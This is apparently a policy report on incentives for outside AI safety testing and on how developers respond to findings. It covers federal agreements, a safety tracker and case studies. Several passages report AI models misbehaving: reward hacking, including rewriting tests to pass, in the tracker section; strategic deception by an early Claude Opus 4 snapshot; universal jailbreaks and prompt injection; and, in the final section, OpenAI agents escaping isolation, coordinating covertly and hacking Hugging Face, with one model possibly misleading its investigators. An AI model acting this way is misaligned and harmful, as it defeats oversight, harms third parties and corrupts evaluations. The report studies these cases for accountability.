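Developers may also volunteer because they expect testing to become compulsory. By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills that would create a federal evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic asked for something similar in an October letter to California's governor, arguing that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that a review finds seriously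 risky, as CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports.

A developer that expects such a law can use voluntary tests to prepare for it and perhaps to influence its terms. Los Angeles restaurants in cities with voluntary display may have cleaned their kitchens because they, too, expected a law. If AI developers improve their safeguards in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of voluntary tests from that of an expected law.

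### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

It commits the companies to four layers of control, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company must monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems it finds. Outside auditors then independently assess the same controls, which is closer to an audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense than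 to a test of one model. Finally, an independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The Accord also deals directly with repairs, which the May announcement leaves to developers and the executive order doesn't address for AI models. But the company polices itself, and the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Responsible Care also lacked explicit sanctions, and its early failure suggests the Accord could fail too.

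The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date. These deadlines make any failure easier to see, at least if the companies disclose whether they have met them.

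*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the Accord with the voluntary pledges many of the same companies made to President Biden in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. Sanger identifies one stronger commitment in the Accord, to bring outside experts into the development process with the power to raise the alarm.

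Signing brings a company no legal protection and might create a legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Its chairman is also a vice chair of the White House task force that is considering how to apply existing liability laws to them. If a company tells the public that an outside auditor checks its controls and then doesn't hire one, the commission could have an easier case against it than against a company that promised nothing.

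### What could reach a smaller developer

A ten-person company gets very little from these arrangements. The Accord's controls don't appear to apply beyond the companies that signed it, and the May agreements are with some of the richest developers in the world. A smaller developer is more likely to respond to pressure from a customer, an insurer or a court.

Government purchasing is probably the simplest incentive to understand. In the earlier example, submitting made sense only if a clean result brought in $214,000, and a single government contract could be worth more than that to a small company. In 2026, California's governor ordered a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, which Ropes & Gray cite as an example of how standards for one purpose can shape a wider market. The scheme would encourage outside testing only if the state accepted test results as evidence.

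Federal purchasing could work in a similar way. WilmerHale expect that parts of the June order may well end up in procurement standards and contracts. Wilson Sonsini add that the cyber defence agency's binding directives to other agencies often end up in contracts with suppliers. Such requirements would apply to suppliers of all sizes, and small ones would have more trouble paying to meet them.

Insurers could in theory offer discounts to developers that submit to testing, though none of the federal agreements or orders provides for insurance. Suppose an insurer covers the $50 million incident from the earlier repair example. If the premium is fixed, the developer has even less reason to pay for a repair, but the insurer saves $500,000 on average for each percentage point by which the repair lowers the probability of an incident. It could pass some of this saving on to developers that have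 had an outside evaluator test their models and have fixed the problems found. For the discount to work, the insurer would need to know which tests predict expensive incidents, and AI insurers may not have enough past claims to work that out.

Protection from lawsuits could be worth more than a discount. The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. This helps developers only if the final law includes it, so the early version isn't a good reason to submit a model. A related proposal, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. That could make good auditors easier to find, but it doesn't reward developers for hiring them.

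If a certificate gave a developer a legal defence for a fixed period, the developer would have less reason to look for new faults after receiving it. The law could reduce this problem by withdrawing the defence from developers that ignored faults they knew about.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. Small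 companies can ask the EU's AI Office for support, but a company that retrains somebody else's model will rarely fall under this chapter.

American state laws also tend to put their heaviest duties on large developers. California's SB 53, from 2025, reserves its strictest rules for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, which makes it harder to leave a lack of outside testing unmentioned. Illinois' SB 315 likewise limits its duties to large developers. These limits spare small companies the cost of compliance but leave them with no legal reason to have a model tested, even if they have weakened its safeguards.

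Very few of the available incentives depend on whether a developer repairs anything:

| Incentive | Who can obtain it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Test findings from CAISSI | Developers with an agreement, so far mostly the largest | Being tested |
| A say in who gets early access to a model | Developers of covered frontier models that join the federal framework | Being tested |
| Removal of export controls | A developer already subject to them | Convincing the government that the risk has fallen, which may require repairs |
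| Good standing under the White House Accord | Its six signatories | Promising audits and repairs, without formal enforcement |
| Certification to sell AI to California | Companies that want state contracts | Passing, though not necessarily an outside test |
| The legal defence in the 2025 version of SB 813 | Developers with a certified model, if the clause became law | Passing |
| Help in showing compliance with the EU's AI Act | Signatories of the code's safety chapter | Being tested, as one of several duties |
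| A lower insurance premium | Any developer whose insurer offers one | Repairing, if the insurer checks |

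## Systematic studies of how AI developers respond

Hardly any of the incentives depend on whether a developer fixes a fault, so it wouldn't be surprising if many faults stayed unfixed. The most direct attempt to count developers' responses is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published through Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. For most of the serious findings they checked, they could not find a specific public response from the company.

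### One serious finding in seven

The Belfer Center researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They split these into 1,120 distinct findings and kept 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard. They judged what counted as a hazard using AI developers' own public safety frameworks, in which companies set out the dangers they watch for. That makes it harder for a company to object that outsiders invented the hazard. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had fixed in advance.

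The researchers then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings (86%) and found one for each of the other 25.

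| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse, about an identifiable model or developer, and possibly a credible hazard | 211 |
| Also a significant risk | 179 |
| With a specific, proportionate and attributed public response | 25 |

Counting only significant findings matters because many of the others may have given developers nothing to fix. The response rate among significant findings is 14%, whereas dividing 25 by 1,120 would give 2%. A response must reach at least level 2 on the five-step scale to count, since describing a finding in a system card isn't a mitigation. The 14% doesn't distinguish between new filters, retrained models and restricted releases.

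The researchers found that policymakers made some use of 40 of the 211 findings, but took binding action in only one case. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories probably cut their emissions because the regulator could shut them down. AI developers have had much less reason to expect a penalty for ignoring a finding.

The Belfer Center study finds limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. It compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes.

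Before this count appeared, Casper had also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which calls for much deeper audits. Fixing the risk criteria in advance limits how much his support for stronger oversight can affect the result, but someone still has to judge whether each response was proportionate.

### Repairs that the count misses

The 154 could include faults that a developer left alone, repaired inadequately, repaired fully without telling anyone, or announced as fixed but credited to its own staff. The 86% figure is therefore not the share of serious findings that companies ignored.

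Developers probably fix many faults privately before a release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding whether to release a model. If a developer fixes a fault during that cycle, the evaluator may never publish it, in which case neither the fault nor the fix enters the Belfer Center sample. The sample therefore probably overrepresents faults that were still unfixed when outsiders wrote about them.

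Developers can also have decent reasons for keeping quiet. A detailed account of a new filter may help attackers, and some findings may be wrong. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the tests behind them are rigorous and inform decisions, and notes that evaluations vary in rigor. A developer that learned of a fault in August 2026 also had less than four months to respond before the study came out, which may be too little time to retrain a model.

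The next table shows how much these unknowns could matter. It starts with the 25 known responses and adds private repairs at invented rates. The last column assumes that internal staff would have caught 70% of the repaired faults in time, as in the earlier example of ten flaws.

| Share of the 154 that developers repaired privately | Significant findings with any repair | Significant findings with a repair that needed the outside test |
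|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 4% |
| 10% | 23% | 7% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 57% | 17% |

So 14% probably underestimates how often developers fix the problems outsiders find, but it could still overestimate how often the outside test caused the fix.

Companies also influence which findings look serious. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind's outside evaluators chose their own methods, but company experts then rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports. If they rated a finding as minor, the company would have little to announce.

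A publicly announced fix may not work, either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of that OpenAI model. In such cases, outsiders know the company says it has dealt with a problem, but have to take its word that the safeguards now work.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group of unreported faults. Researchers could create one by finding 100 minor faults in models on sale, reporting a random 50 to the developers, and checking all 100 a month later. If developers had fixed 40 of the reported faults and 25 of the unreported ones, the reports would account for about 15 of the 40 repairs. Researchers couldn't ethically withhold reports of faults that help people make weapons, so the experiment would provide little evidence about how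 developers respond to the most important findings.

Even with these gaps, the 86% is hard to dismiss. A company that fixed a serious fault because of an outside test could gain some goodwill by saying so, and developers like to mention their work with outside evaluators. If most of the 154 faults had been quick and easy to fix, more companies would probably have claimed credit. But the laboratory experiments on disclosure suggest that customers often don't penalise silence, which gives companies less reason to announce their fixes.

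A simple change in reporting would settle many of these cases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a developer could publish a response to each assessment, stating which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each one and the deadline, and then post regular progress updates. Researchers could then tell whether a developer has refused to fix a problem or is just late in fixing it.

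### Who gets tested, and who stays out of the count

Many government tests leave no public report to study. By May 2026 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not say how many were public. The centre did publish a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

The unpublished tests could include most of the cases where testing led to a fix, or very few, and the public has no way to tell. The Belfer Center sample has 179 significant findings in 449 reports, or about 0.4 per report. At that rate, 40 unpublished evaluations would add 16 significant findings, and if developers had fixed all of them, the overall response rate would rise from 14% to 21%. But a government team that spends weeks on an unreleased model with its safeguards removed may well find more problems than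 the average published report contains. If each evaluation produced five significant findings and developers fixed them all, the rate would be 59%.

Published tests cover a small group of developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports dated from 16 April 2025 to 22 September 2026. METR did four of the evaluations in partnership with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. The sixth covered models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, without either company's involvement. A study of how developers responded to METR's voluntary tests in that period would therefore rely mostly on evidence from OpenAI.

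The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers more companies. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One area, risk assessment, has six indicators. Three of these concern outsiders: independent review of the company's safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bounties for people who report faults. The other three concern internal tests. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) also graded companies on risk assessment, so the two sets of grades can be compared.

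| Company | Risk assessment, winter 2025 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, six got a lower grade the second time and only Meta got a higher one. This is some evidence against the idea that repeated public grades steadily push companies towards better testing. But the experts choose their own weights, and they may have expected more as models became more dangerous. A lower grade could also reflect weaker internal testing, because the published grade covers both internal and outside testing. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in this area, partly for its varied work with external testers, even though OpenAI's grade had fallen.

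Headcount doesn't explain the grades. Alibaba and Meta have far more staff than Anthropic but received an F and a D+ respectively, while DeepSeek and Mistral have fewer and also received Fs. None of the nine companies, and no developer on METR's list, is nearly as small as the ten-person developer that an open service might attract, so there is no response rate to report for small developers.

The grades show whether companies test their models and how well, but not whether they act on the results. The Index's recommendations give more information about that. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that tied release decisions to crossing a danger threshold. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from senior executives, could halt a deployment, and OpenAI's leaders could overrule its own Safety Advisory Group. An evaluator could give any of these companies an excellent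 report that no one there was bound to act on.

Some of the Index's evidence also comes from the companies. Five of the nine answered its survey in 2026, and those five have the highest overall scores. Answering the survey counts towards a company's grade for information sharing, as does endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Neither shows whether the company fixes faults in its models, so the overall score is a poor guide for customers who want to know that.

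### A tracker that doesn't wait for applicants

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes safety scores for leading models. Developers don't have to apply, so a developer that expects a bad score can't avoid it by staying away. This removes one of the main weaknesses of voluntary testing.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It lets others reuse the results if they credit the source. But it carries out private evaluations for AI developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also sells protection against attacks on AI systems, which gives it an incentive to show that models are vulnerable. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also develops models, helped it create 12 of the 17 benchmarks. Those 12 cover business risks such as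 data protection, cybersecurity and bias.

Two of the remaining benchmarks have produced the most striking results. One measures reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. The other measures indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The table combines figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

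| Test | Model | Developer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | 2.5% |
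| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Some of the differences are very large, but the small ones deserve little weight. The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's, but not for the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan's announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7%, slightly below the figure in the press, which is another reason to ignore tenths of a point.

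The prompt-injection figures need some care too, because they show how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the failure rate would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

If attempts were independent, a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts would mean that a single attempt succeeds about 17% of the time, and a 2.3% rate would mean about 0.16%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, but the calculation shows how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success.

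Google has the best models on the prompt injection test and the worst of those listed on the reward hacking test, but these are different models from separate lines, Gemini 4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A fair comparison between developers would need to match models by capability, price and release date. So would a comparison between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection than closed ones. However, two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest reward hacking rates.

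Nvidia's model had the worst prompt-injection score of all, so the company's partnership evidently didn't prevent an embarrassing result. However, that benchmark isn't one of the 12 that Nvidia helped develop.

### What a second set of scores could show

A single test gives a developer's critics little to compare. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past the safeguards on each platform in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. In response, all four companies described their work to strengthen safeguards. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and had captured only one point in time. It also withheld its prompts and methods, so outsiders can't repeat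 the test to see whether the companies' work has been effective.

By repeating its tests, a tracker could expose some of the private repairs missing from the Belfer Center count. Suppose hidden instructions defeat a chatbot 60% of the time when the tracker publishes its score, but only 10% of the time three weeks later, though the chatbot's name hasn't changed. The developer has almost certainly changed something, whether or not it says so. Repeated tests could also catch a safeguard that gets weaker after launch, when outside evaluators have finished testing it.

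For this to work, the tests have to stay comparable. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are getting more sophisticated, according to iAfrica, so a tracker that never updated its attacks would soon be too easy. But if it does update them, scores may get worse even though no model has changed. Open-weight models can help because a downloaded copy stays the same, so the tracker can run old and new attacks on it and measure how much harder the test has become.

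Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Hygiene scores at Los Angeles restaurants rose after inspectors began handing out grade cards, which gives that hope some support. But the tracker had only just launched in December 2026, and even a clear improvement in 2027 would have several possible explanations.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that developers would have improved anyway. Customers who let AI agents read their email have their own reasons to demand protection from prompt injection, and new models may resist it better because of research that began long before the tracker existed. Chance could also make the worst performers appear to improve. If each of the 25 reward-hacking scenarios counts as one independent observation, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10). The last-place result is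 probably due partly to bad luck, so that model's successor will tend to score better even if the developer does nothing.

A third possibility is that developers train their models to pass the test. The work with Nvidia is meant to give developers open resources for finding and reducing risks, but a developer could tune its model to the published examples and leave similar faults in place. For example, a model that stopped cheating in 25 familiar scenarios might still cheat in a new one. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test.

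A tracker could separate these explanations by withholding some scores. Suppose it runs 20 tests and, for the first year, publishes the scores from only 10, chosen at random. Models initially fail 40% of the time on both sets. A year later, they fail 20% of the time on the published tests and 30% on the others. General progress should have affected both sets, so publication probably accounts for the extra 10-point drop on the published tests. The tracker would also need new scenarios for the same 10 hazards, to check that developers haven't just learned the published questions. If models failed the new scenarios 30% of the time, as they did the unpublished tests, the extra gain would be mostly preparation for the test.

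This design would leave customers without half of the safety scores for a year. It could also underestimate the tracker's effect if a developer embarrassed by one published score improves all of its safeguards. Comparing developers that the tracker covers with those it leaves out would measure that wider effect. But a tracker of leading models covers the developers that journalists, customers and governments watch most closely, and those developers might have improved faster than the others even without the tracker.

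## Individual cases of models changed, delayed or left alone after testing

The Belfer Center researchers found specific public responses to only 25 of 179 significant findings. Unlike that count, individual cases sometimes show how quickly a developer acted, whether its own staff already knew about the fault, or whether anyone checked the repair. Almost all the detailed cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies wrote most of the accounts themselves.

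### Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISSI, then called CAISI, had early access, which helped its staff learn how the system worked, but they attacked it only after release. They found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time.

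According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers reported the flaws immediately and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which is unusually fast for a level 2 response.

The test very probably caused the repair, since OpenAI learned of the flaws before it acted and credits CAISI by name. CAISI's specialists first thought that other protections in the product made the flaws useless to attackers. They changed their minds after combining expertise in ordinary computer security with expertise in attacking AI agents. Without the outside test, a company team that found the same flaws could easily have stopped at the first conclusion.

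OpenAI released the product before anyone found the flaws. If CAISI had attacked the product during its early access, OpenAI might have made the same one-day repair before launch.

### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it far more access than an attacker would have. It provided unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

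The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The two teams met about once a week, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. Some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to extra training for the filters. The filters are separate from the main model, so this is still a level 2 response.

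OpenAI doesn't give dates for individual repairs or say how many reports led to one. It "triaged" every report, meaning it assessed how urgent each one was, but some may have led to no change.

There is some evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger during the work. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings while developing it, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account first. The same evaluator attacked the system before and after the changes, which is better evidence than a developer's assurance that it has fixed a problem. But OpenAI published no before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell how much harder the attacks became.

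It is less clear how much credit UK AISI deserves. OpenAI ran three other campaigns to test these safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours, and those testers could have found some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI also believes that malicious users, without UK AISI's deep access, would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures, so a few of the repairs may have closed gaps that nobody would have used.

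### Anthropic's filters

Over the year to September 2025, CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help from its Claude models. They tested both before and after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access similar to what OpenAI gave. The testers could work on models with no, partial or full protection, and they saw design documents, lists of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters assigned to each attempt. The teams were in touch every day during critical periods.

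Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found. It patched one group of weaknesses and improved its filters in response to others. After one universal jailbreak, it decided to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of attacks instead of just blocking that jailbreak. It was still using the latest jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

These are also level 2 responses, although a redesign takes much more work than a patch and should protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic explicitly says that the discovery prompted the redesign, but not how long the redesign took or whether it was finished before Claude Opus 4 went on sale. Anthropic also pays members of the public to report faults, and one of them might have found the same weakness later.

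OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed them the same day, and on 25 September NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" at the two companies. Both agencies referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, so their statements provide only limited independent confirmation. The agencies knew what had happened and would probably have objected to a serious error, but they also had reason to welcome a public success. Neither company described a finding that it had decided not to fix.

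### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic contracted Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a copy saved during development). Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally. Apollo also judged that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

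Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice in May 2025, two days after Anthropic released the finished model. The released model was a later version than the snapshot Apollo had tested, so Anthropic hadn't simply overruled Apollo. In the system card, Anthropic attributes most of the snapshot's bad behaviour to its tendency to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it). Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. They didn't think this was the only cause, and they made several changes to the training before the release.

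Anthropic's own tests suggest that the changes worked. In one set, Anthropic instructed the model to run applications that would deceive and harm their users, such as a medical advice service selling sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied far less often, at the rate of earlier Claude models.

Retraining is a level 3 response, but Apollo probably wasn't the main cause. Anthropic says Apollo's findings largely matched what Anthropic's own staff had already seen in the snapshot. Apollo's blunt advice may have made the repair more urgent, but there is no public evidence that it did. The system card doesn't date Apollo's tests, so outsiders can't work out how long the retraining took.

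The system card contains no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic used its own similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on sale. It gave fair reasons for doubting how well Apollo's results reflected ordinary use, since most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal no matter what, and some contained obviously invented company names. But a retest using the same artificial scenarios would have let Anthropic measure how far the deception had fallen between the two versions.

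A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again for the final evaluation, but thought it far worse that other companies neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them. Anthropic did publish Apollo's advice, and outsiders might otherwise never have known that a retest was needed.

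### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

The clearest case of a model released before outside testing had finished is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026. UK AISI tested its hacking ability and the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing it. The institute found the model to be the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. Transformer reported that it could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

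Specialists at UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them to try, including during longer tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI tried to check the final version but couldn't because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which draws on the institute's own account.

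OpenAI released the model anyway. It said publicly that other outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as the company's strongest to date, which could be true even if a specialist could still have defeated them within a day.

The updates are a level 2 response. UK AISI probably deserves credit for them, since OpenAI made them after learning of the jailbreak and no account says the company had already found it. But UK AISI couldn't confirm by testing that the last fix to GPT-5.5 worked. In 2025, by contrast, it and OpenAI had repeated a cycle of testing and repair for months.

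A short delay might not have cost much. At the invented rate of $10 million for two weeks, two days would have cost about $1.4 million. If someone had fixed the configuration problem, UK AISI could have retried its existing jailbreak almost at once and spent another six hours looking for a new one. Failing to find a new one wouldn't have proved the safeguards secure, but the retry would have shown whether the known jailbreak still worked. OpenAI may have felt that its other testers had answered that question. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that UK AISI advised against the release, which it had no power to stop.

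### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies of them as agents, programs that work through a task on their own. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet, but they found ways to communicate with each other and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

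Unlike in the other cases, the outside evaluators arrived after the harm had occurred. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at the company but stayed for six, and they took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised. The evaluators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't run the main model themselves.

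In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later described its output as often wrong or overconfident.

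OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the outside report, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the company's report at 37 pages and the outside one at 91. By then OpenAI had already made most of the changes it announced:

| Period | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 to 8 July, before the attack | Removed exposed passwords and rebuilt an internal software service that agents had misused |
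| 20 to 28 July, before agreeing terms with the outside team | Deactivated and encrypted the research model, tightened controls on its infrastructure, and reported a flaw to the software's maker |
| 29 July to 26 August, while the outside team was at work | Announced a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest training run on hold, and published new rules for monitoring agents |
| From 27 August | Restarted the large training run on 28 August |

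The outside investigation can't have caused anything in the first two rows. By 28 July, OpenAI had already described shutting down the model in its updates (OpenAI, 2026), and the investigators didn't have an agreement until the next day.

The third row is harder to judge. OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the incident itself, and early evidence about Astra, a new model whose hacking ability might reach "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that evidence came mainly from internal tests, together with "expert assessments". OpenAI didn't cite the METR and Redwood investigation as a reason. Some of the pause may also have fallen before 29 July, since OpenAI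 announced it only afterwards.

OpenAI could learn from the investigation before the report was finished, because the investigators shared drafts. They say that their work partly informed OpenAI's own account, and it may also have helped to correct OpenAI's explanation. On 21 July OpenAI believed that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, because many already had an answer and expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also includes this explanation.

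Even here, OpenAI's own analysis could have been enough to prompt its plan to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. Both teams concluded that impossible tasks had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Someone who saw only the plan might credit METR and Redwood with the idea.

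The most visible change after the report came out was that OpenAI resumed the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI linked this decision to new safety and security requirements in its *Path to Astra*. The outside report neither supported nor opposed the decision, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

The pause affected models that OpenAI intended to release, so it may have delayed a launch. If so, OpenAI's response to the incident as a whole reached level 4. Its visible response to the outside report reached only level 1, because OpenAI referred readers to the findings without linking any specific fix to them. OpenAI has since arranged longer visits from outside assessors, though it announced them only in November.

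OpenAI had an internal warning six weeks before the attack. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. When other staff dealt with a related outage on 5 July, their leaders didn't understand what the earlier observations meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and the attack followed. The company's new rules set out when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a run. An outside evaluator's warning could be missed in the same way if it went only to the team that had arranged the test.

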